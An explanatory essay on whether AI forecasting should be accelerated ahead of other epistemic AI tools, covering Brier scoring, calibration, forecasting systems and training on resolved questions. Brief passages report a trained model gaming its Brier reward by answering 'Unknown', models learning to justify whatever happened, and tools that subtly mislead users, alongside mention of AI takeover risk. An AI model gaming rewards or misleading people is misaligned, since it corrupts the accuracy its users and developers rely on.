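# Whether AI Forecasting Should Be the First Epistemic AI Tool to Accelerate

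## What AI forecasting systems are and how a forecast is scored

An AI forecasting system is a language model, usually combined with search and other software, that estimates the probabilities of future events, such as OpenAI filing for a stock-market listing before a certain date. These systems are one kind of epistemic AI tool. Such tools are AI applications meant to help people or institutions form accurate beliefs, and they also include automated fact-checkers and programs that help people reason about ethics. Some researchers and funders want the most useful of these tools to arrive sooner than they would through the market alone. Because money, skilled people and computing power are scarce, they have to decide where to start, and forecasting is a common choice.

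Epistemic AI tools are a broad category without clear boundaries. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes them as tools that help people understand what is true and what is likely to happen. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes software that adds context to misleading content anywhere on the internet and software that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences. Forethought's later *Design sketches* (2026) groups forecasting with scenario planning and automated analysis of public information. In scenario planning, a program simulates the same situation many times to find what might drive different outcomes. The automated analysis covers what companies and politicians are doing now, and why. These projects would probably compete for many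 of the same engineers and donors.

### Speeding up a chosen tool

Deliberate acceleration means spending money, talent or computing power to make a chosen application arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued for it in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), and 80,000 Hours drew much of its guide from their paper. Their concern is existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. They regard rapid AI progress as the largest source of this risk, but they also think some AI applications could reduce it.

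They expect general progress in AI to produce most useful applications eventually, but think outside effort can make a particular one arrive somewhat earlier. If an application is obviously profitable, companies will build it quickly, and outside effort might speed it up by only weeks or months. If the commercial incentive is weak or the application is hard to envision, the gain could be many months or even years, though they find it hard to imagine gaining decades. Even a small gain can matter when the technology moves fast, because a protective capability might then arrive before the dangerous one it protects against.

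They name four ways to get the gain. People can collect training data and write tests that developers will compete on. They can build the scaffold, the software around a model that runs searches, splits up questions and combines answers. They can persuade AI companies or governments to give an application more computing power. And they can work on obstacles to using the finished application, such as a clumsy interface or a lack of trust.

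In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider two objections to accelerating particular AI applications, an approach they call "differential application development". Donated effort may just displace work that companies would have done anyway, and cheaper automation may let someone redo the work later for almost nothing. They reply that a temporary lead is worthwhile if it comes at a critical time or if early progress compounds. That seems right, but it makes the value of acceleration depend heavily on which application is chosen.

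Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 2025 proposal lists forecasting tools in the first row of a table of promising epistemic applications, above AI for collective epistemics (such as fact-checking) and AI for philosophy, but it does not rank forecasting above the other two. Its recommendations include building AI forecasting systems, as one example alongside curating datasets for automated alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The proposal also does not rank epistemic applications above its other two groups, which are tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation, and tools aimed at specific dangers, such as monitoring for pandemic pathogens. A footnote adds that the categories are not definitive.

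Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has shown a clearer preference for forecasting. Its *Request for Proposals* offered around $8–10 million for two areas, AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning. Its staff wrote that they were more confident about their vision for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, though they warned that this assessment might reverse. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also lists automated forecasting systems as an area, but 80,000 Hours puts fact-checkers ahead of forecasting in its list of examples. Some people in the field therefore lean towards putting forecasting first, but this is hardly a consensus. Their usual reason is that people can score a forecast against what happens,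 so the details of scoring matter a good deal.

### One question from start to finish

The 2026 sketches describe a user typing "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" Nobody could grade an answer to that, so the system would first turn it into several precise questions. For each one, it would look up how often similar things have happened before, search for newer information and produce a probability. It would then explain the results in plain language and warn the user about any gap between the precise questions and what they had in mind. Standard accuracy scores measure only the probabilities, not how well the system chose the questions or explained the answers. In most contests, the organisers supply the precise questions.

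One such question, from Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, was "Will China's youth unemployment rate be greater than 18.0 for August 2024?" On that page, the forecasting platform compares AI systems, or "bots", with its Pro forecasters, top forecasters it pays to serve as a human benchmark. The wording fixes the country, the statistic, the month and the threshold, and a rate of exactly 18.0 would count as No. Resolution criteria have to settle what the wording leaves open, such as whose figure counts and what happens if the publisher delays or revises it. Resolution is when the outcome becomes known and the organisers can score the forecasts under rules they fixed in advance. Those rules are hard to write. In the contest behind Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which ran from January to April 2026, the organisers had to annul 30 of 327 questions.

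Every question also needs a closing time, after which nobody can change a forecast. In the bot contest that Metaculus (2024) ran that summer, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted.

The forecasters then produce their probabilities. Metaculus runs its own bots, which use a fairly simple method. The software searches the news and gives the language model the question, some background, the resolution criteria with their fine print, a summary of the news and the date. The model is instructed to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out to be No and one way it could turn out to be Yes. It is also instructed to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. The model ends with a percentage. The software generally repeats this five times and submits a combination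 of the results.

On the Chinese unemployment question, the bots forecast 62% and the Pros 6%. Unemployment had jumped in July, and the Pros relied on the seasonal decline of earlier years. The August rate was above 18.0, so the question resolved Yes. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the bots get (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14 and the Pros get (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88. Metaculus chose this question as an example of the bots' biggest wins, so it is very weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

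Superforecasters are a better-known human yardstick than pros. They are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events. After each year, Tetlock and colleagues picked roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them to work in teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* popularized the term. Researchers now recruit superforecasters to compare with machines, which is expensive. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose questions are constantly renewed, gave language models 1,000 questions and its human forecasters 200 of those.

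### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which anyone can get without knowing anything about the question.

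The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster who knows this reports r. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − r)². Otherwise the score is r². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²,

which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, and no choice of report can change it. The second term is the price of misreporting, which is zero at r = q and grows in both directions. With a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises that to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

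Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting one's real belief, and nothing else, gives the best expected score. The Brier score, which squares the difference between probability and outcome, is strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking rules are not. For example, suppose a rule used the absolute difference without squaring it. If the true chance of an event were 70%, an honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 100% would have an expected penalty of 0.30. Forecasters who understood the rule would round every forecast to 0% or 100%, and their readers couldn't tell a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

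The result assumes that forecasters care about their expected score. Someone paid only for finishing first in a large field may do better by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. The rule also doesn't make forecasters' beliefs accurate. If a forecaster thinks the chance is 70% when it is really 30%, the rule still encourages them to report 70%, and their scores will be bad.

### Calibration

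Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single 70% forecast of an event that doesn't happen is almost no evidence about it. Three in ten such events should fail to happen.

Calibration is useful because it lets a reader take a forecaster's probabilities at face value, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the spring 2026 contest, about 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who knew that figure in advance could have answered 33% to every question, without reading any of them, and had near-perfect calibration.

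The Brier score rewards forecasters for separating likely events from unlikely ones, as well as for calibration. If 33 of 100 questions resolve Yes, answering 33% every time gives an average score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A second forecaster might give 85% to 20 of the questions, of which 17 resolve Yes, and 20% to the other 80, of which 16 do. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.15. The improvement (0.068 before rounding) equals the squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall 33%, averaged across the questions. Coefficient Giving's definition of accuracy likewise combines calibration with informativeness, meaning how much probability a forecaster gave to the events that occurred. If a forecaster separates events well but gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, a formula can correct them afterwards.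 A formula can't fix a constant 33% forecast, because the forecast contains no information about which events are more likely.

Telling two decent forecasters apart takes many questions. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question in a set, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first has an expected lead of 0.01 per question. Chance has a much larger effect on any single question, where the second forecaster does worse by 0.07 if the event happens and better by 0.13 if it doesn't. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much an average varies by chance, only after about 340 independent questions.

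This is one reason to automate the writing of questions. Karger and colleagues draw their benchmark's questions from nine sources, five of which are databases for which a program generates questions from templates. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether a conflict database will record more riots in the Philippines over a certain 30 days than its average for the preceding year. Such questions resolve without dispute, but the answers still take time to arrive, from seven days to ten years on ForecastBench. Until questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms resolve, the organisers score each forecast against the human crowd's latest forecast.

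Some questions are also much easier than others, so some contests use relative scores, which compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus has a head-to-head score that, for a question resolving Yes, equals 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one side's probability to the other's. On the Chinese unemployment question, the bots would have gained about 234 points over the Pros. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but this score has no limit as a probability approaches zero. The Pros gave a 0.7% probability to a Metaculus bot reaching the top 100 of a 2025 tournament, and the bots gave it 81%. A bot did reach the top 100, so the Pros would have lost about 475 points under the same formula.

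## The argument for putting forecasting first

Being able to score forecasts isn't enough to make forecasting the best place to start. Chess programs are even easier to score, and nobody proposes accelerating them to make society wiser. The full argument also needs claims about the value of accurate beliefs, the questions that forecasters would answer and the timing. Its parts are spread over several essays, and fit together roughly like this:

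1. If powerful people had more accurate beliefs, they would avoid some very costly errors.
2. People can score forecasts, so developers can measure progress and train systems to improve.
3. Forecasts about AI bear directly on when advanced AI will arrive and what governments and companies should do about it.
4. Effort now changes which tools exist, and who has them, when the important decisions come.

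The conclusion that forecasting should be the first epistemic tool to accelerate depends on how it compares with other tools. Even if all four premises are true of forecasting, another tool could still be a better use of the money.

### Unforced errors

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover, but he thinks many of them underestimate the risk. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He makes a similar argument about human extinction, since very few powerful people want it and he strongly suspects that the rest could stop those who do.

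This is one person's subjective probability, and it assumes that accurate beliefs would change what people do. The head of an AI company might put the risk at 20% and continue anyway, because rivals would. Better forecasts might make an agreement between the rivals more attractive, but they wouldn't end the race. Finnveden also thinks that political and self-serving incentives distort people's beliefs today, in addition to any shortage of evidence or skilled labour. If someone underestimates a risk because their job depends on it, a more accurate forecast may not help much. He is more hopeful about cases where the truth is clear, because he thinks people often choose to learn it when the choice is unambiguous.

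The early months of COVID-19 are a more familiar example. On a podcast, Vaintrob recalled that people weren't treating ventilation as a key issue, that schools kept their windows closed and that mask production didn't ramp up. No party benefits when its constituents die, so even advice from partisan AI systems might have helped a lot. These look like avoidable mistakes, but even a perfect forecast of next month's case numbers wouldn't have shown a headteacher that opening the windows would help. Headteachers needed to know how the virus spread, which a good research assistant could have explained. So the example supports epistemic tools in general more than it supports forecasting.

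Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has a much broader idea of forecasting and expects more from it. He claims that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. Voters who trusted the forecasts would know that a candidate was predictably terrible, and someone about to start an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot could see the forecast and decide not to. He expects more capable organisations to coordinate better, which might mean fewer wars. He also expects more experimentation, because people could better tell which radical projects were worth trying. All of this requires good forecasts on personal or unusual questions, which are very different from the standardised questions in most contests.

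Better foresight would also help people with bad aims. Gooen suggests that governments might use it to control their populations, and that companies might predict customers better than customers can predict themselves. AI developers might also use it to make their systems more capable without making wiser choices in general. He thinks this is unlikely overall, because developers would have to become much smarter about building AI but not about making it safe, even though safety would benefit them too.

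A commenter on a post by Lizka Vaintrob described a more worrying case, in which an authoritarian government gets the tools first and uses its superior strategic insight to entrench itself permanently. The government wouldn't have to mislead anyone, and the public might never learn that the technology existed. Vaintrob shared the concern and replied that differences in access matter as well as the kind of application. Finnveden would like powerful epistemic tools to become widely available quickly. If the tools are powerful enough, he thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that these groups can check each other.

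Gooen also replies, more generally, that developers should use the tools they build to judge whether further improvements would do more good than harm, and stop if the answer is ever no. He thinks this could cap the harm from altruistic development. But whether a technology will be good for the world overall is among the hardest questions to forecast, because the answer takes years to become clear, depends on what many other people do and has no agreed measure. A system could be excellent at predicting next month's elections but useless for this kind of question. Even if one group stops, others may be able to continue from its published methods.

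### What a score makes possible

In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt use "ground truth" to mean some independent signal of whether a tool's output is good. They think AI coding agents are so capable partly because developers have great access to ground truth about which code works. Most epistemic tools can probably become fairly useful without it, by relying on the underlying model's general good sense. But making a tool very good is harder when developers can't tell whether a change has improved it.

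Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt expect ground truth to matter more as AI systems take over research and development. Human judgement can substitute for it, but human judges become relatively more expensive as the rest of the work gets cheaper. An automated research process could try thousands of changes to a forecasting system and keep those that improve its score. If the same process worked on a philosophy tool, it might keep whatever changes people found satisfying and produce a tool that was persuasive but wrong. They call it "epistemic misalignment" when a tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing, and consider it less of a concern for forecasting.

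The supply of questions can also grow with computing power. Finnveden imagines AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other systems forecasting the answers, and others reading the paper the next day to resolve them. Earlier automated efforts relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited the variety of questions, so Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) have since built a system that generates and resolves questions, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Scores also let outsiders follow progress over time, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent record for the quality of AI philosophy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), for example, covers four quarterly contests in which Metaculus compared bots with its Pro forecasters on the same questions.

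Among the alternatives, fact-checking is probably the closest to forecasting in having ground truth to check answers against. A fact-checker can establish today whether a politician said something, but deciding whether an accurate statement is misleading takes editorial judgement.

Argument mapping, in which a tool lays out arguments, counterarguments and replies as a branching tree, has much less evidence to draw on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, points out that philosophers who have read the same literature can reach very different conclusions. A map of that literature wouldn't settle who was right.

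Negotiation support gets a different quick signal, which is whether people accept a proposed deal. Vaintrob imagines AI delegates that go through a huge number of proposals and bring back a promising one for the people they represent to accept or reject. Acceptance shows that those people like the deal, but not that they will still like it in five years or that it is fair to outsiders.

Forecasting does well in this comparison, but a score can still lead developers to put their effort in the wrong place. As accelxr points out in *Automated Oracle*, forecasters gain little on the Brier score by getting 1% risks right. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1% and a system says 0.1%. This understates the danger tenfold but worsens the system's expected score by only about 0.00008 (0.009 squared). Saying 60% for a fair coin flip worsens it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much. Developers who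 train only on Brier scores therefore have very little reason to fix the mistake about the disaster, which is the kind Finnveden's argument is about.

A logarithmic score treats the two mistakes more equally, with expected penalties of about 0.014 and 0.020. But a single confident wrong forecast can dominate the average on a small set of questions, and no scoring rule can quickly distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1% when the events are so rare.

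### Understanding and building

Finnveden would like AI to become good at "understanding" faster than it becomes good at "building". His examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building includes coding, robotics, and research and development in AI and biology. He suspects, but is not confident, that this order would be safer. New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could help people avoid both.

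He gives four reasons to think that building technology and understanding the world don't always go together. People who build technology usually get better feedback from the world, and they typically find it easier to make precise mathematical models. Their work is also more specialised and modular, while understanding requires a lot of messy information from different fields. Finally, understanding is more exposed to political bias. He says there are exceptions to all four.

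Understanding needs special help partly because its feedback is usually poor. Forecasting is a very large exception. A system that makes thousands of short-range forecasts and gets a score for each is learning in conditions more like a programmer's than a philosopher's. This feedback makes forecasting an attractive place to start, but if ordinary AI development goes wherever feedback is easy to get, forecasting may also be the kind of understanding that needs donors least.

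Dai has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy, partly because training requires either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and these fields lack both. AI might even slow these fields down in absolute terms if it gets better at producing plausible arguments, or at convincing people that their bad ideas are good, than at making real progress. In a comment under Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026), by Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt, Dai argued that this is already happening. AI has improved rapidly at coding and mathematics, but Dai still can't give it a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its assessment of the conclusions. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether such a lag is inevitable.

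If Dai is right, the ease of scoring forecasts is a reason to spend scarce money elsewhere, which seems like a serious problem for the argument. But Dai also noticed a consideration on the other side. AI could plausibly speed up strategy and philosophy more than science and technology, which may have to wait for experimental results that strategy and philosophy seemingly don't need. Dai wasn't sure what followed from this.

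Funding the kinds of reasoning that are hardest to score is also difficult in practice. A funder who spends $10 million on AI for philosophy may be unable to tell afterward whether the tool reasons better or only sounds better. Hard-to-score reasoning may need the help more, but there may be no reliable way to provide it.

In his plan for long-range forecasting, Finnveden expects there to be no ground-truth data to train on for questions more than a year ahead. For questions one to twelve months ahead, he expects enough data to learn which types of reasoning tend to work, but not enough to train in a lot of opaque habits. He would therefore use these medium-range questions as a "lab" to test which arguments, and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to accurate forecasts. In separate studies, a hostile team would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible to see whether people noticed.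 People would have to be able to understand the findings, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly", so that they could apply them where no score is available.

This is probably the best answer to Dai, because it makes forecasting a way to improve reasoning that nobody can score. It also favours systems whose methods people can understand over systems built only to top a leaderboard. If a system won every contest with methods nobody understood, researchers would learn little from it about how to reason. It is unknown whether the findings would transfer, since rules that work for elections six months away may not work for a technology without precedent.

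### Forecasts about AI itself

A general forecasting system could cover any subject, but people who worry about AI particularly want answers about AI. Estimates of when AI will reach various levels of ability affect how soon safeguards have to be ready. Vaintrob thinks it is at least as important to work out which AI-driven changes will come first. People discussing AI often assume that the most dangerous systems will arrive in a world that earlier AI hasn't really transformed. If that is wrong, Vaintrob expects most current preparation to be far less useful than it could have been, or almost worthless. People might wish they had prepared for enormous political will or inadequate governments, or had learned how to run large automated research projects.

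Forecasters can ask precise questions about the order of events. For example, they could estimate the chance that a government will require licences for the largest AI training runs before any leading company automates most of its research. The question would need a definition of "most", but it would resolve as soon as either event happened. An organisation that expected the licences first could plan to work through regulators.

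A question can be important even if no one can forecast it well, and good scores on monthly questions are only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting rarer and more distant events. Finnveden notes that it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether they correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, the score comes too late to be of much use. The argument for forecasting depends on the same forecasts being both scorable and important for AI policy, and many are only one or the other.

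Some questions can matter to policy and also resolve within months, such as whether a bill will pass this session or how much computing power a company will have by June. Forecasts on these questions could give useful early warning, but they would be much less valuable than knowing how the whole transition to advanced AI will go.

### Whether early effort lasts

Finnveden is less confident that early effort has lasting effects than that good beliefs matter, but he gives five reasons to think it could:

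- Political and self-serving incentives make society's beliefs worse than they could be, and these incentives won't automatically go away as AI improves.
- People who start with poor methods find it hard to tell which methods are better, so bad habits can sustain themselves, and so can good ones.
- People may support a new method more readily while they still expect it to confirm what they believe.
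- AI companies might continuously invest in forecasting and strategic analysis, or they might concentrate almost entirely on technical research. He can easily imagine both, though he admits this could just reflect his own ignorance.
- Whether leaders have AI help with an important decision may depend on how quickly the tools reached them.

The third reason seems to apply especially to forecasting. A ministry might agree to publish an AI system's forecasts of whether its policies will meet their targets before it has seen any of them. It would probably be much less willing if it already knew that the system gave its flagship policy a 15% chance.

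Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt add two ways that AI could make early conditions persist. AI-generated content becomes training data for later models, which can then repeat its accurate or inaccurate claims. Early systems also shape what users expect and therefore what companies can sell. In the past, the need for human effort limited how far a society's beliefs could be pushed in one direction, and people had time to adapt. Cheap AI labour reduces the need for that effort, and rapid change leaves people less time to adapt. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the order in which people build the tools could matter a great deal.

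Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also give reasons to doubt the case for forecasting. They expect that as AI systems take over more of the development work, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. They also think that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting, and that data infrastructure might be the most useful contribution in the near term. Finnveden's earlier essay likewise favours projects that greater computing power won't make obsolete and that industry isn't already doing.

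Ground truth also makes the timing argument weaker for forecasting than for other tools. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt worry about "trust lock-in", in which an early but mediocre tool wins people's trust and better ones can't displace it. This is their main concern about tools that track misinformation. A mediocre forecasting tool is easier to displace, because a rival can publicly beat it on the same questions. That helps users but makes being early less valuable. A philanthropist who wanted to prevent bad lock-in might therefore do better to start with fact-checking.

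Early work could still matter as a demonstration. Finnveden suggests that a glimpse of very capable AI forecasting might lead governments and companies to invest and prepare sooner, even if the system itself soon became obsolete. He is only somewhat enthusiastic, because people may judge AI by how clever a model seems in general, or by how quickly it is changing the world, and pay little attention to a forecasting benchmark.

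### What a forecast is worth to a decision-maker

A simple calculation shows how accurate forecasts create value. Suppose a government can build a safeguard that costs 10 and returns 30 if AI systems automate AI research within two years, but nothing otherwise. The government thinks the chance of automation is 40%. Without a forecast, its expected net return from building is 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2, which is better than doing nothing, so it builds the safeguard.

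With perfect foresight, it would build only when automation was coming. It would gain 20 in 40% of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an expected value of 8.

Now suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether or not automation is coming. The forecaster correctly predicts automation in 32% of all cases (0.4 × 0.8) and wrongly predicts it in 12% (0.6 × 0.2). If the government builds only when the forecaster predicts automation, it can expect 0.32 × 20 − 0.12 × 10 = 5.2, which is 3.2 more than it could expect without the forecast.

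The forecast is valuable because it can change the decision. Building makes sense whenever the chance of automation is above one in three. A prediction of automation raises the government's estimate from 40% to about 73%, so it builds. A prediction of no automation lowers the estimate to about 14%, so the government saves its money. A forecaster who always said 40% would be perfectly calibrated here but add nothing. The forecaster who is right 80% of the time would also add nothing if the government had started at 90%, because it would still build after a prediction of no automation, which would leave its estimate at 69%.

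So far in this example, the government has always followed the forecast. If it does so only one time in four and otherwise builds as it would have without a forecast, the average gain falls from 3.2 to 0.8. When accuracy is above about 57%, the average gain is the share of forecasts the government follows multiplied by (14 × accuracy − 8). Below that, following the forecasts brings no gain.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Gain if heeded 25% of the time | Gain if heeded 50% of the time | Gain if always heeded |
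|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Accuracy and use multiply, so a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. If the government listens to an 80% accurate forecaster a quarter of the time, making the forecaster perfect raises the gain from 0.8 to 1.5. Getting the government to listen half the time instead, with accuracy still at 80%, raises the gain to 1.6 and might be cheaper.

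Accuracy and adoption may be linked, however. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt expect an impressive track record to help a lot with adoption. If so, better accuracy would make forecasts both more useful and more widely used. But a two-year forecast takes two years to score, so the government would have to trust the 80% figure largely because of the forecaster's record on shorter questions.

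## Building, training and testing systems on past questions

The Metaculus bots described earlier follow a fixed routine. More elaborate systems let the model direct its own research, then do more to combine and correct the answers. Developers improve these systems mostly through backtests, which are tests on questions that have already resolved. A backtest can give a score within hours, while a live test may take months. Much of the appeal of accelerating forecasting first comes from this speed, so it matters whether the scores are reliable.

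### From a question to a probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, all running the same language model, research each question separately. Each agent chooses its own searches, using the results of one to decide on the next.

The company Cassi had the top AI entry on ForecastBench's live leaderboard in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how Cassi's system works. The system first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries, then retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency. If the question were whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June, the sub-questions might cover recent inflation and the bank's past behaviour. Several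 models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Both systems make several forecasts because an agent may miss a key article or fix on the wrong base rate in any single run. Averaging forecasts that differ also gives a lower (better) Brier score than the individual forecasts get on average. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80% and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the 70% forecast is again better by 0.01.

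A plain average of forecasts is hard to improve on. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten forecasts and write a final one, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements between the ten and runs new searches to settle them, for example by checking a base rate. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when the supervisor reports high confidence in the change.

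The system's Brier scores on 498 past ForecastBench questions show what each step adds:

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With the final recalibration | 0.1076 |

### Recalibration

The last step corrects the model's forecasts, which Alur and colleagues found were too close to 50%, perhaps because of how AI companies train models on human feedback. For example, the model might forecast 60% when 85% was right. When asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would last another month, it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

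Their correction is called Platt scaling. If p is the original forecast and a is a constant, the corrected forecast is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. The system uses a = √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 4.34, which is a probability of 81%. The same formula changes 30% to 19% and leaves 50% unchanged.

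Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves its Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.04 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The correction therefore improves the average score only if events that the system puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. It makes a forecaster who is already well calibrated less accurate. It also pushes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.

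### Training on outcomes

These methods leave the underlying model unchanged, but researchers can also train it on resolved questions with reinforcement learning. The model reasons its way to a forecast, software computes a reward from the outcome, and training makes reasoning that earned high rewards more likely. A model's knowledge mostly stops at a cutoff date, so researchers can have it forecast later events whose outcomes they already know. In *Future-as-Label*, a 2026 paper on this kind of training, the forecasting model receives only material from before the forecast date, and a separate program with access to later information determines the outcome.

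Training takes many thousands of questions, more than people have written for forecasting platforms. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated them from news. A language model wrote up to three questions about each of 248,321 articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer and picked the best of those left. Over 40% of the selected questions still contained the answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search removed those that still contained it. This process reduced about 745,000 candidates to 52,183 training questions. Training on questions with the leaked answers left in made the model worse at forecasting.

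Chandak and colleagues trained their model to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. When they rewarded it only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, because a correct guess at low confidence brought very little reward. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut that share to about 4%. The finished model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size.

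In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones, with the negative Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the model's Brier score was 0.215 before training and 0.190 after (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. The 0.190 combines seven runs, but a second training method reached 0.192 without combining runs, so training probably explains most of the gain. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the trained model still trailed the market by more than it had improved.

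Outcomes are a noisy training signal, because a model that gives 95% to a coin flip gets a good reward half the time. In one early version of Turtel and colleagues' model, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance. Other versions began to produce gibberish or switch between English and Chinese. Removing a step that rescaled the rewards, and penalising nonsense, reduced these problems. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to produce reasoning that justifies whatever happened.

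One way to reduce the noise is to reward forecasts for being close to the market price instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that small models improved a lot after training this way on 512 Polymarket questions. But a model trained to copy the market also learns its mistakes, and most questions that a government or charity would want to ask have no market price.

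The most impressive result so far comes from Mantic, a forecasting company that trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, reports the model's results on questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for forecasts of 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%.

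Mantic's scaffold seems to have made training more effective. The model gained about seven points from training when it had Mantic's research and a tool for combining scenarios, but only three without them. It also made different mistakes from other models. The best mixture of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

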